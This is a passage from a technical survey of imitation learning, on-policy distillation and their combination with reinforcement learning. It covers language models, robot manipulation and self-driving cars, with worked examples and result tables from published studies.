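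The learner's old texts drop out of training as it writes new ones, so the dataset doesn't grow as it does in DAgger. The teacher also supplies probabilities, whereas DAgger's teacher names a single action.

A similar problem to the cliff problem arises here. Thinking Machines gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The learner treated it as arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what came before. A low penalty on a token therefore means that the teacher would have continued the same way, and the token may still be wrong.

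In MiniLLM, the training signal for each token also includes the penalties on later tokens. Thinking Machines tried something similar and saw no improvement. Summing the penalties also favoured short texts, so Gu and colleagues had to correct for length to stop the learner from giving empty answers. They also found that small learners sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. To counter this, they drew each token from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% learner, which resembles DAgger's mixing. Those repeated phrases are a counterexample to Thinking Machines' claim that the reverse KL score is "unhackable", and the score is only as good as the teacher's judgement of text it would not have written.

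### What it has achieved

Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD on T5 models that are small by current standards, with learners of 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. Training on the learner's own texts improved its scores 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarising, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school arithmetic. In summarising, this method did better with 5% of the news articles and no reference summaries than ordinary distillation did with all the articles and their summaries.

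Large developers adopted the method in 2025. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the smaller Qwen3 models in two phases. The models first learn to copy answers written by larger Qwen3 models. They then write their own answers, and training brings their token probabilities closer to the larger models'. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the report compares the second phase with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point. The comparison uses benchmarks including AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

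| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying teachers' answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, including its reinforcement learning. The method uses little compute to pass on a skill that some model already has. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for smaller models that also handle images.

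To repeat the result with its own tools, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 worked answers, which brought the model's score on AIME'24 to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimated that, if the trend continued, fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million worked answers to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation. The lower figure applies when the worked answers already exist, and the higher one when the teacher has to generate them.

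A separate experiment gives a cleaner comparison with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics for 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps. It did nearly as well when it practised by writing 5,120 answers to a single problem. One prompt can be enough because the states include everything the learner writes after the prompt, and thousands of attempts at one problem pass through many of them.

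The method can also restore skills that other training has damaged. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and general chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher brought the instruction score back to 83% and raised the document score to 41%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own answers preserved the skill much less well. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on unaltered samples of the model's own writing, its instruction score fell. The company attributes this to small random differences between batches, which move the model away from its starting point, so that the fixed samples no longer match what it writes and the training becomes off-policy.

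*GLM-5* (2026) describes this kind of repair as the last stage in training a large language model. GLM-5 is trained in separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, and each round can erode what the model learned in earlier ones. Saved copies of the model from the earlier stages therefore serve as teachers, each on the kinds of prompts it was trained on. The score for each token is the formula above with its sign reversed. This score doesn't require comparing several answers to the same prompt, so GLM-5 writes only one answer per prompt at this stage, compared with 32 in its reasoning stage. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 similarly uses several teachers to combine specialised models into one.

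### Software agents

A software agent may take 80 turns to fix a bug, reading files, running tests and editing code. Before each turn, it reads its earlier commands and their output, so an early mistake remains in its input. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such agents drift from their teacher and tested a variant of DAgger to address the drift.

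They compared two learners, of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert whose runs the learners had been trained to copy. They collected 50 runs from each model on 10 bug-fixing problems. A separate model turned the full history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories got similar lists. For each turn, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to groups of ten histories and calculated the Fréchet distance between learner and expert, which grows as the two distributions differ more in their centres or spreads.

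The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low. The exact values mean little, because ten histories are too few to estimate a distribution in 4,096 dimensions, and the distance reflects differences in writing style as well as in what has happened to the code. But a difference in style alone would probably show from the first turns, so the later growth is decent evidence that the runs really diverge.

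Their remedy, *on-policy expert corrections*, starts each run with the learner. The expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and continues to the end. It receives the whole history, reformatted to suit it, with no indication that another model wrote the first part. In one example, the learner spent 29 turns rereading the same few files without finding the bug. The expert then took over, found the bug, wrote a fix and tested it.

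In plain DAgger, the expert would suggest one action at each turn, and there would be no easy way to tell whether a suggestion was good. If the expert instead takes over and finishes the job, the project's own tests can check the result. Lauffer and colleagues kept only the runs that passed and trained the learner on the expert's turns alone, keeping the learner's own turns as context. They also discarded runs with an identical action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. This method loses DAgger's guarantee, because once the expert takes over, the states are no longer ones the learner would have reached by itself.

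SWE-bench Verified is a test made of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. The learner with 32 billion parameters solved the following shares of it:

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |

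With about the same number of runs, the learner solved 23 more problems when corrections replaced half the full expert runs, a relative improvement of 13%. For the smaller learner, the relative improvement over cloning was 14%. On 500 problems, chance alone gives each of these scores a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Lauffer and colleagues also reported scores of 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% for early, middle and late takeovers, but these differences are too small to show that later takeovers help more.

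The choice of training data mattered as much as the corrections. When the larger learner also trained on its own turns, its score fell from 40% to 31.8%, which erased nearly all the benefit. Leaving in the repetitive runs cut the score from 40% to 36.4%, although they made up less than 4% of the data. Training only on the learner's own successful runs severely hurt the larger learner and did little for the smaller one. So it was not enough to train on the states the learner reached, because the data also had to show a better policy acting in them.

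### The price of labels

At five images a second, a 1,000-image lap in Super Tux Kart takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds of steering, so one person can manage twenty laps in just over an hour. The Mario experiment collected about 100,000 states, far more than most people would want to label. AggreVaTe demands even more of the expert, who must complete a whole run to evaluate a single action. People also find the mixed rounds difficult. Wang and Kantor (2026) explain in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the robot oscillate.

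Scoring the learner's runs with a teacher model adds relatively little time. In Thinking Machines' main experiment, the teacher accounted for about half the arithmetic but a smaller share of the time. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a method that uses three fixed models, one with 8 billion parameters and two with 4 billion, instead of a single 4-billion-parameter teacher. This lengthened a training step by only 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds, because the learner's own writing takes up most of the time. Expert corrections take longer because the expert has to write the rest of every run. In the main batch for the larger learner, 62% of the runs ended in a working fix, compared with only 12% in a harder batch.

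The results of Foster and colleagues suggest that labels are more likely to be worth collecting when the learner can't represent the teacher's policy. This is often the case when a small model copies a large one.

### The teacher as a ceiling

The distillation penalty averages zero when the learner's probabilities equal the teacher's, and the learner then has nothing more to learn from training. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), a study of small models, found that learners usually hit another limit before matching the teacher. After on-policy distillation, a learner's accuracy with one attempt never reached its accuracy with many attempts before distillation. The gains came from problems it could already solve occasionally. Smaller learners stayed further below their teachers.

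This fits how the method works, because the learner gets a score only for tokens it writes and so can't pick up a step it would never try. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own texts can introduce such steps, which is why Qwen3 and Thinking Machines did that first. But the ceiling on results over many attempts may not be absolute. In the Qwen3 report, distillation also improved results when the model had 64 attempts at each problem.

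A learner trained to match its teacher's probabilities can still score differently from the teacher on a test. Some of Gu and colleagues' learners scored higher than their teachers on overlap with reference answers. Gu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the teachers, which had learned only by copying fixed texts, were themselves affected by distribution shift.

One way to aim higher is to exaggerate what the teacher has learned. *Learning beyond Teacher*, the work that introduced this idea, compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the learner before distillation. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) gives the score for each token as

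$$\lambda\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{ref}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{learner}}}{p_{\text{ref}}} .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the reference cancels out and leaves ordinary on-policy distillation. Suppose the reference is evenly split between two tokens, the teacher prefers the first by 80% to 20%, and $\lambda$ is 1.25. The learner's best policy is then to choose the first token about 85% of the time. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports better results with $\lambda$ above 1 than with the standard method. But raising $\lambda$ above 1 amplifies the teacher's differences from the reference, so it helps only where those differences are improvements, and it would also exaggerate any fault the teacher has acquired.

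A reward from outside the teacher avoids that limitation. Agarwal and colleagues combined the two by maximising

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\text{divergence from the teacher}]$$

on texts the learner wrote. In their test the learner summarised news articles, and the reward came from a separate model that judged whether each summary followed from its article. The learner's summaries became more factually consistent than those of its teacher, a model 12 times its size. Increasing $\alpha$ brought the summaries closer to the human-written ones but reduced the gain in consistency.

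## How are recorded demonstrations combined with practice for reward?

In the summarising experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the learner outperformed its teacher because part of its training signal came from an outside reward. That learner could also query the teacher at any time during training. Often an engineer has only recorded demonstrations and a way to score the learner's own attempts. The engineer can then use the recordings to give the learner a starting point, add to its practice data, add a term to its loss, or define the reward. This choice affects how much the demonstrations influence the learner's behaviour in states they don't cover.

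### Copying first, practising afterwards

The simplest method is to train a policy to imitate the expert and then improve it with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player at Go, first learned to predict 30 million expert moves and then improved by playing against itself, as *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) describes.

Starting from demonstrations matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the learner tries. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot hand to move a ball, hammer in a nail, open a door and turn a pen. When only finishing the task was rewarded, a hand that began with random movements never completed the first three tasks, so it received no reward and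 learned nothing.

Policies cloned from 25 demonstrations per task also usually failed. One policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. Even so, once the hand is holding the hammer, it is much more likely to hit the nail by accident and earn its first reward.

In this design, once practice begins, the recordings influence the policy only through the weights already learned from them. This wastes information, because a hand that can't yet hold the hammer properly learns little from the part of the recording that shows how to strike, and by the time it can, the recording is no longer in use. Practice can also erase the expert's habits, since the reward may not favour them, though engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy.

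### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Many reinforcement learning methods store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on samples from it. These methods can learn from steps that another policy took, so the expert's recordings can go into the buffer too. Hester and colleagues did this for Atari games with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD).

Their learner estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. It usually plays the action with the highest value. Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

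$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it received and $s'$ is the next state. The maximum causes trouble with recordings. An Atari player has 18 possible actions, and the expert took only one of them at each step, so the values of the others are mostly guesses. The maximum selects the most optimistic guess, and later updates spread it to earlier states.

DQfD therefore adds a second loss in the demonstrated states:

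$$\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\,] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and the margin $l$ is zero for that action and positive for every other. If the expert's action has an estimated value of 5, another action has 7, and the margin is 1, the loss is 3. It reaches zero only when every other action's value is at least 1 below that of the expert's action. The learner therefore starts by copying the expert, and further practice can refine its value estimates.

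The learner trains only on the demonstrations before its first game. It keeps the demonstrations permanently but overwrites its own old games. The margin loss does not apply to states from its own play, so there it learns only from the score.

DQfD did better than a similar method without demonstrations over the first million steps in 41 of 42 games. That method needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, which pure copying is not designed to do.

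*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) dropped the imitation loss. Its method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), starts from an untrained network and draws half of every training batch from the recordings and half from the learner's own practice. The recordings don't have to show good behaviour, because the learner uses them only to find out what followed each action.

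RLPD limits optimistic guesses about an action's value with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. The weights of the last layer then cap the estimated value of any action, tried or untried. The learner can still try actions the expert never took, but it is less likely to choose one because its value was overestimated. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm.

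This freedom means the learner may not inherit the expert's safe habits. If an expert driver gives cyclists plenty of room, an RLPD learner evaluates that choice only by the reward that followed. When the reward doesn't depend on the gap, a wide pass scores no better than a close one.

### An imitation loss that fades

Another option is to keep copying during practice and reduce the weight on it over time. With $J$ for the expected reward and $L$ for the cloning loss, the learner maximises

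$$J(\theta) - \lambda L(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the imitation weight. Only the first term extends beyond the recorded states.

Rajeswaran and colleagues used a version of this, called DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), after cloning. Each round of training follows the gradient

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in\text{practice}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{(s,a)\in\text{recordings}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,w_k .$$

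The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The weight $w_k$ in round $k$ is $0.1 \times 0.95^k$ times the largest advantage in the current practice data. The factor $0.95^k$ halves about every 14 rounds and had fallen to about 7% of its starting value by round 52, when the hand moved the ball successfully 90% of the time.

With demonstrations, getting that far took the equivalent of 5.8 hours of robot practice, with a reward only for finishing. Without them, it took 98 hours, even with a carefully designed reward for partial progress. The policy trained with demonstrations also performed better when the size and mass of the ball changed. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of human strategies. They had also added a little noise to the hand's motors while recording, which may have helped by adding corrections to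 the data.

But practice helps only in the states the policy reaches while practising. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) repeated the ball task with the original demonstrations. The policy practised in a region 0.3 metres wide and succeeded there more than 95% of the time. Over a working area 0.5 metres wide, it succeeded only 69% of the time. That figure includes the central region where it had practised, so its success rate outside that region must have been below 69%.

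If the teacher is a policy rather than a recording, the fading term can cover the learner's own states. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) did this in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their loss at training step $k$ is

$$\ell_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{learner}}),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which differs from forward KL only by an amount the learner can't change. The learner generates all the states, as in DAgger, but it also earns reward. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) supports this choice of states. Learners trained on their own states matched the teacher much better outside the commonly visited ones than learners trained on the teacher's states.

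Schmitt and colleagues tested kickstarting on 30 tasks in three-dimensional virtual worlds, scored so that 100 is human level. A small teacher scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of experience. A larger learner matched that score after about 1 billion frames and eventually reached 56.9. The teacher's weight was almost zero after 2 billion frames.

Schmitt and colleagues set that schedule automatically. They trained a population of learners that gave the teacher's influence different weights, and the weaker learners periodically copied the settings of the stronger ones. The teacher's influence therefore tends to last only as long as it improves the score. Nothing in this method specifically preserves a cautious habit that lowers the score.

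### What happens as the imitation weight falls

Return to the car behind a cyclist, and suppose the expert always waits. The reward counts progress but not the cyclist's safety, so overtaking earns one point more than waiting. If this state comes up equally often in the recordings and in practice, a learner that waits with probability $p$ is maximising

$$(1-p) + \lambda\log p .$$

For any $\lambda$ up to 1, the best choice is $p = \lambda$. In a state the expert never demonstrated, the second term is missing, and the best choice is never to wait.

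| Imitation weight | Waits in the demonstrated state | Waits in an undemonstrated state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The reward determines behaviour in the undemonstrated states from the start, and gradually comes to determine it in the demonstrated states as the weight on the demonstrations is lowered. Kickstarting differs because its teacher term applies in every state the learner visits. While that term is still strong, the right-hand column would match the middle one, provided the teacher also waits in the undemonstrated states.

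In the table, the learner can treat the two states separately. A real network uses the same weights for both, so a car that has learned to wait behind bicycles may well wait behind its first cargo bike. How long this habit lasts depends on the reward. If waiting and overtaking earn the same reward, practice does not directly favour changing the habit, but if overtaking earns more, practice gradually removes it. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same division in driving, where the policy copies experts in familiar states and relies mainly on reward elsewhere.

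### A learned reward for resembling the expert

In 2016 Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses practice but needs no hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner receives reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. As the learner improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences.

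Given equal numbers of examples from each, the best possible discriminator assigns a pair the probability

$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)}$$

of coming from the expert, where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are how often the expert and the learner produce it. The learner can fool this discriminator completely only by visiting the same states as the expert and acting the same way in them.

This gives GAIL a way to learn recoveries that the demonstrations don't show, which cloning lacks. Suppose the car has drifted a metre from the lane centre, where the expert never went. Every action there scores badly, but actions after the car returns to the centre score well, so with enough practice the car can learn to steer back.

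However, the learned reward measures resemblance to the demonstrations, so an unusual but harmless position can score as badly as a dangerous one, and a light scrape during an otherwise normal drive may hardly affect the score. When Lu and colleagues tested a GAIL-type driving policy, its failures included many small sideswipes, which they suggest happened because nothing explicitly penalised collisions. Hester and colleagues point out that methods of this kind also do not learn from the task's own reward, so nothing trains the policy to do better than the expert.

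### LUFFY: expert solutions among the learner's own attempts

Language models usually practise in groups. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the model writes several answers to one problem and gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 for each correct final answer and 0 for the rest. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} .$$

Training makes tokens more likely if they come from answers with positive advantages and less likely if they come from answers with negative advantages. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, where it most needs help.

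Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, put a correct solution by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, into each group. Their method, LUFFY, uses seven of the learner's own attempts and one expert solution. Suppose all seven attempts fail. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/8 \times 7/8}$, or about 0.33. Each failure then has an advantage of about −0.38 and the expert solution has +2.65. (In their experiments Yan and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, which gives −0.125 and +0.875. The ratio is the same.)

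The expert's influence shrinks as the learner improves. If six of the seven attempts succeed, the expert solution has an advantage of +0.38, the same as each of the learner's own successes. If all seven succeed, the expert's advantage is zero. Unlike under DAPG's schedule, the expert's influence fades separately for each problem.

The expert solution still needs a correction because the learner did not write it. The usual correction weights each token's contribution by the learner's probability for that token divided by the probability under the policy that wrote it. Yan and colleagues set the second probability to 1, so they can use solutions from any source without knowing the original probabilities. The weight is then the learner's own probability, $\pi$, and the update towards the expert's token becomes proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$.

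This push almost vanishes for tokens the learner considers unlikely, which may include the very steps it has yet to learn. In tests of this version, the model mainly reinforced expert tokens it already favoured, and its answers quickly lost variety. LUFFY replaces $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, which changes the push to

$$\frac{0.1\,\pi(1-\pi)}{(\pi+0.1)^2} .$$

The table compares the push before multiplication by the advantage, with ordinary cloning added for reference.

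| Learner's probability for the expert's token | Cloning | Mixed group, no reweighting | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Cloning makes the largest updates on the tokens to which the learner gives the lowest probability, and some of those are only quirks of the expert's style. LUFFY's updates are largest for tokens with a probability of about 8%, so it favours steps to which the learner gives a low but not negligible probability. Yan and colleagues argue that this lets the model learn useful reasoning without copying rigidly. They report that its answers stayed more varied than in ordinary reinforcement learning, and that it kept improving after the version without reweighting had levelled off.

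### Did mixing really help?

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on about 45,000 problems. They tested it on six sets of mathematics problems and, to measure how it handled unfamiliar material, on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. LUFFY averaged 50.1 on mathematics and 57.8 on the unfamiliar material, compared with 48.2 and 44.8 for copying followed by reinforcement learning.

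The large gap on unfamiliar material suggested that plain copying had made the model rigid. LUFFY gained only half a point over reinforcement learning alone, which scored 57.3 on the same material. LUFFY's clearest success was with Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics. On a hard set of problems, ordinary reinforcement learning fell to zero reward, while LUFFY kept improving.

A year later, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) disputed this comparison. It reported two faults in the software used to train the copying baseline. The more serious one was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When part of the computation was moved off the GPU to save memory, each update used only the first of several small batches and silently dropped the others. The second fault gave the wrong weight to answers of different lengths.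 LUFFY was trained with different software, so the first fault affected only the baseline.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults and repeated the experiment.

| Training | Source | Mathematics | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | Yan and colleagues | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Copying alone | Yan and colleagues | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | Yan and colleagues | 48.2 | 44.8 |
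| LUFFY | Yan and colleagues | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Copying alone, corrected | Limozin and colleagues | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning, corrected | Limozin and colleagues | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY, repeated | Limozin and colleagues | 46.3 | 58.0 |

They ran LUFFY only once, and it scored lower on mathematics than in the original paper. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the corrected two-stage method also beats LUFFY's original score, by 6.9 points. The difference was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where the two-stage method averaged 43.7 on five sets of mathematics problems and LUFFY averaged 14.4. After the copying stage, Llama could solve about 60% of the training problems when practice began, so most groups probably contained a success to learn from. LUFFY's learner began near zero and had to learn the basics from the one solution in eight that came from an expert.

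Part of the original worry about copying still holds after the correction, because copying alone did worse than LUFFY on unfamiliar material. It scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as guessing among four options, and the practice stage raised this to 40.6%. Whether the model practises at all therefore seems to matter more than the order of copying and practice.

Limozin and colleagues tested only mathematics training on two fairly small models, and they note that mixing might still help after a proper copying stage. SRFT, a mixed method they did not rerun, has a reported score of 62.5 on the unfamiliar tests, higher than their own result.

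Mixing may be more useful when there are no complete solutions to copy. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, trained web-search agents using records of correct actions without the reasoning behind them. Their agent sees part of such a record, as a plan, only when all its own attempts at a task have failed. The system then looks for the shortest part of the plan that leads to a success, because longer plans produced attempts less like the agent's unaided behaviour and made training riskier. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.9% with this method, compared with 25.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Overall, the method did about as well without a copying stage as copying followed by reinforcement learning.

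*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises another problem with LUFFY-style data: a fixed solution fits the learner less and less well as the learner changes. Its method lets an already trained policy adjust a few tokens in one attempt out of 16, and stops this after 60 training steps.

### Rare situations on the road

Driving tests behaviour at the edge of the demonstrations more directly, because recordings of competent drivers contain few dangerous moments. In 2018 Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, at the self-driving company Waymo, reported in *ChauffeurNet* that cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They added artificially disturbed versions of the expert's driving, some of which ended in collisions, and penalised the bad outcomes.

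Four years later, Lu and colleagues, most of them also at Waymo, added practice for reward. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their combined method, BC-SAC, maximises expected reward plus a weighted cloning term. The reward only penalises the car for getting within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, so the car has to learn everything else about good driving from imitation.

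The researchers found difficult situations using a model that predicts whether a planning program will have a collision or near miss when it drives a segment in simulation. They used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity, which is hard to measure directly. The table gives the share of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, and how far it got compared with the human driver. All four policies were trained on the hardest 10% of segments.

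| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| GAIL-type imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the best imitation policy. Across all segments, the two performed too similarly to distinguish. This would be expected if reward matters most where demonstrations are scarce. But although the hard segments were rare, the training data included similar ones, so the results provide little evidence about situations that appear in neither the recordings nor the practice.

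Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, applied the idea to a policy that drives from camera images. They collected 2,000 hours of human driving and picked out 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic. From each clip they built a realistic three-dimensional scene that could produce the camera images for paths the car had not taken. The policy practised in 3,968 of these scenes and was tested in the other 337.

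The car loses reward for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path, or pointing too far from that path's direction. Training alternates between reinforcement learning and imitation steps. All the versions below began with the same kind of imitation training, so "reinforcement alone" describes only the last stage of training.

| Last stage of training | Collision ratio | Average deviation from the human path |
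|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| Reinforcement alone | 0.143 | 0.345 |
| Both, four reinforcement steps to one of imitation | 0.089 | 0.257 |

These collision ratios correspond to roughly 77, 48 and 30 collisions in the 337 test scenes. The advantage over imitation is too large to be chance, and the advantage over reinforcement alone probably is too. The best mixture is less certain. Mixtures of two to one and eight to one gave collision ratios of 0.137 and 0.125, and Gao, Chen and colleagues appear to have compared the mixtures on the same scenes they used for the final result, which would overstate the advantage of the best one.

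### What the reward leaves out

Both driving papers present reward as a way to fill gaps in the demonstrations. Lu and colleagues call reinforcement learning a "fail-safe" for unfamiliar dangers. Their collision results and those of RAD support this, but both rewards penalise collisions directly, so the results could equally mean that practice corrects only the faults the reward measures.

RAD includes a good test of that reading. Gao, Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for hitting moving objects and kept the other three. The policy still practised in the same crowded scenes, but its collision ratio was 0.238, no better than the 0.229 from imitation alone, so practice in dangerous situations was evidently not enough by itself.

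The Waymo results are consistent with this. The reward did not count progress or lane discipline. The combined policy covered 88% of the human driver's distance, compared with 98% for cloning. Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 of the combined policy's failures by cause, and in seven of them the car had strayed into another lane or merged badly. None of the 40 failures they examined from the GAIL-type policy had that cause.

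Adding a small reward for progress got the car moving again without much loss of safety, so an omission is easy to repair once someone notices it. In answer to the general objection, Lu and colleagues reasonably argue that the reward can stay simple because imitation supplies the conventions that are hard to write down. Their policy did learn most traffic rules that way. But imitation is weakest in the states where they rely on reward. If a state is missing from the recordings and the reward doesn't cover a habit, the policy will keep that habit there only if the network generalises it from the recorded states.

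Neither study could properly test a habit such as leaving room for cyclists, because the other road users in both simulators replay their recorded movements and never react to the car, even when a real cyclist would swerve or a real driver would brake. In 15 of the 40 failures of the combined Waymo policy, another road user ran into the car after it had departed from the recorded drive. Some of those failures might have been harmless on a real street, and some close passes that counted as successes might have caused harm.

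## What happens when the teacher takes control during training?

A car that learns by practising for reward has to have some collisions before it learns to avoid them. Collisions are harmless in a simulator, but a real car or robot arm needs someone to prevent the worst mistakes. A teacher who takes control can do that, and can also bring the learner to parts of a task that it would never reach by itself.

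When the teacher takes control during training, it determines some of the states in which the learner practises. If the teacher always steps in, the learner never reaches the states its mistakes would lead to. If the learner always starts from a good state, it may learn how to continue from there but not how to get there.

### Letting the teacher go first

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a teacher acts for the first $h$ steps of an $H$-step task and the learner acts for the remaining $H-h$. At first $h$ is close to $H$, so the learner practises only the end of the task. Whenever the two together score above a set threshold, $h$ falls and the learner takes over earlier, until it performs the whole task alone.

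Working backwards helps when the only reward comes at the end. For example, a lock might open only after 20 correct choices in a row between two buttons, with no sign of progress along the way. Random pressing opens it about once in a million attempts. If a teacher makes the first 19 choices, the learner finds the last one in two attempts on average. The teacher then makes the first 18, and the learner has to find only the 19th because it already knows the 20th. Repeating this for each earlier choice, the learner finds the whole sequence in about 40 attempts.

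Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Simple exploration methods, such as occasionally trying a random action, can need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task, but with a suitable teacher the number grows only polynomially. The teacher's actions can be poor, but it must visit each state at least $1/C$ times as often as the best policy does, for some constant $C$.

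The method was tested on a simulated robot arm, with a teacher cloned from demonstrations. The table shows the proportion of grasps that succeeded. The last column gives results for a variant that picks the teacher's share of control at random in each run.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Reinforcement learning with stored demonstrations | Teacher first, shrinking share | Teacher first, random share |
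|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object | 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% | 89% |
| One particular object | 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% | 53% |
| Any object | 20,000 | 92% | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| One particular object | 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% | 56% |

With 20 demonstrations, the teacher nearly always failed, yet the learner did far better. With 20,000, the method helped less. The random variant learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good, so Uchendu and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from the good starting states rather than their order. But the order mattered in some simulated mazes. In a medium-sized one, the variant that shrinks the teacher's share scored 87 and the random variant 56, compared with 33 for the same learning method without a teacher going first.

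Shrinking the teacher's share also answers part of the objection, because the learner eventually has to reach the later states itself. However, a bad teacher can hold the learner back. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a teacher that stands still in a maze, which would keep the learner at the entrance until the teacher's share ran out.

### Expert openings for language models

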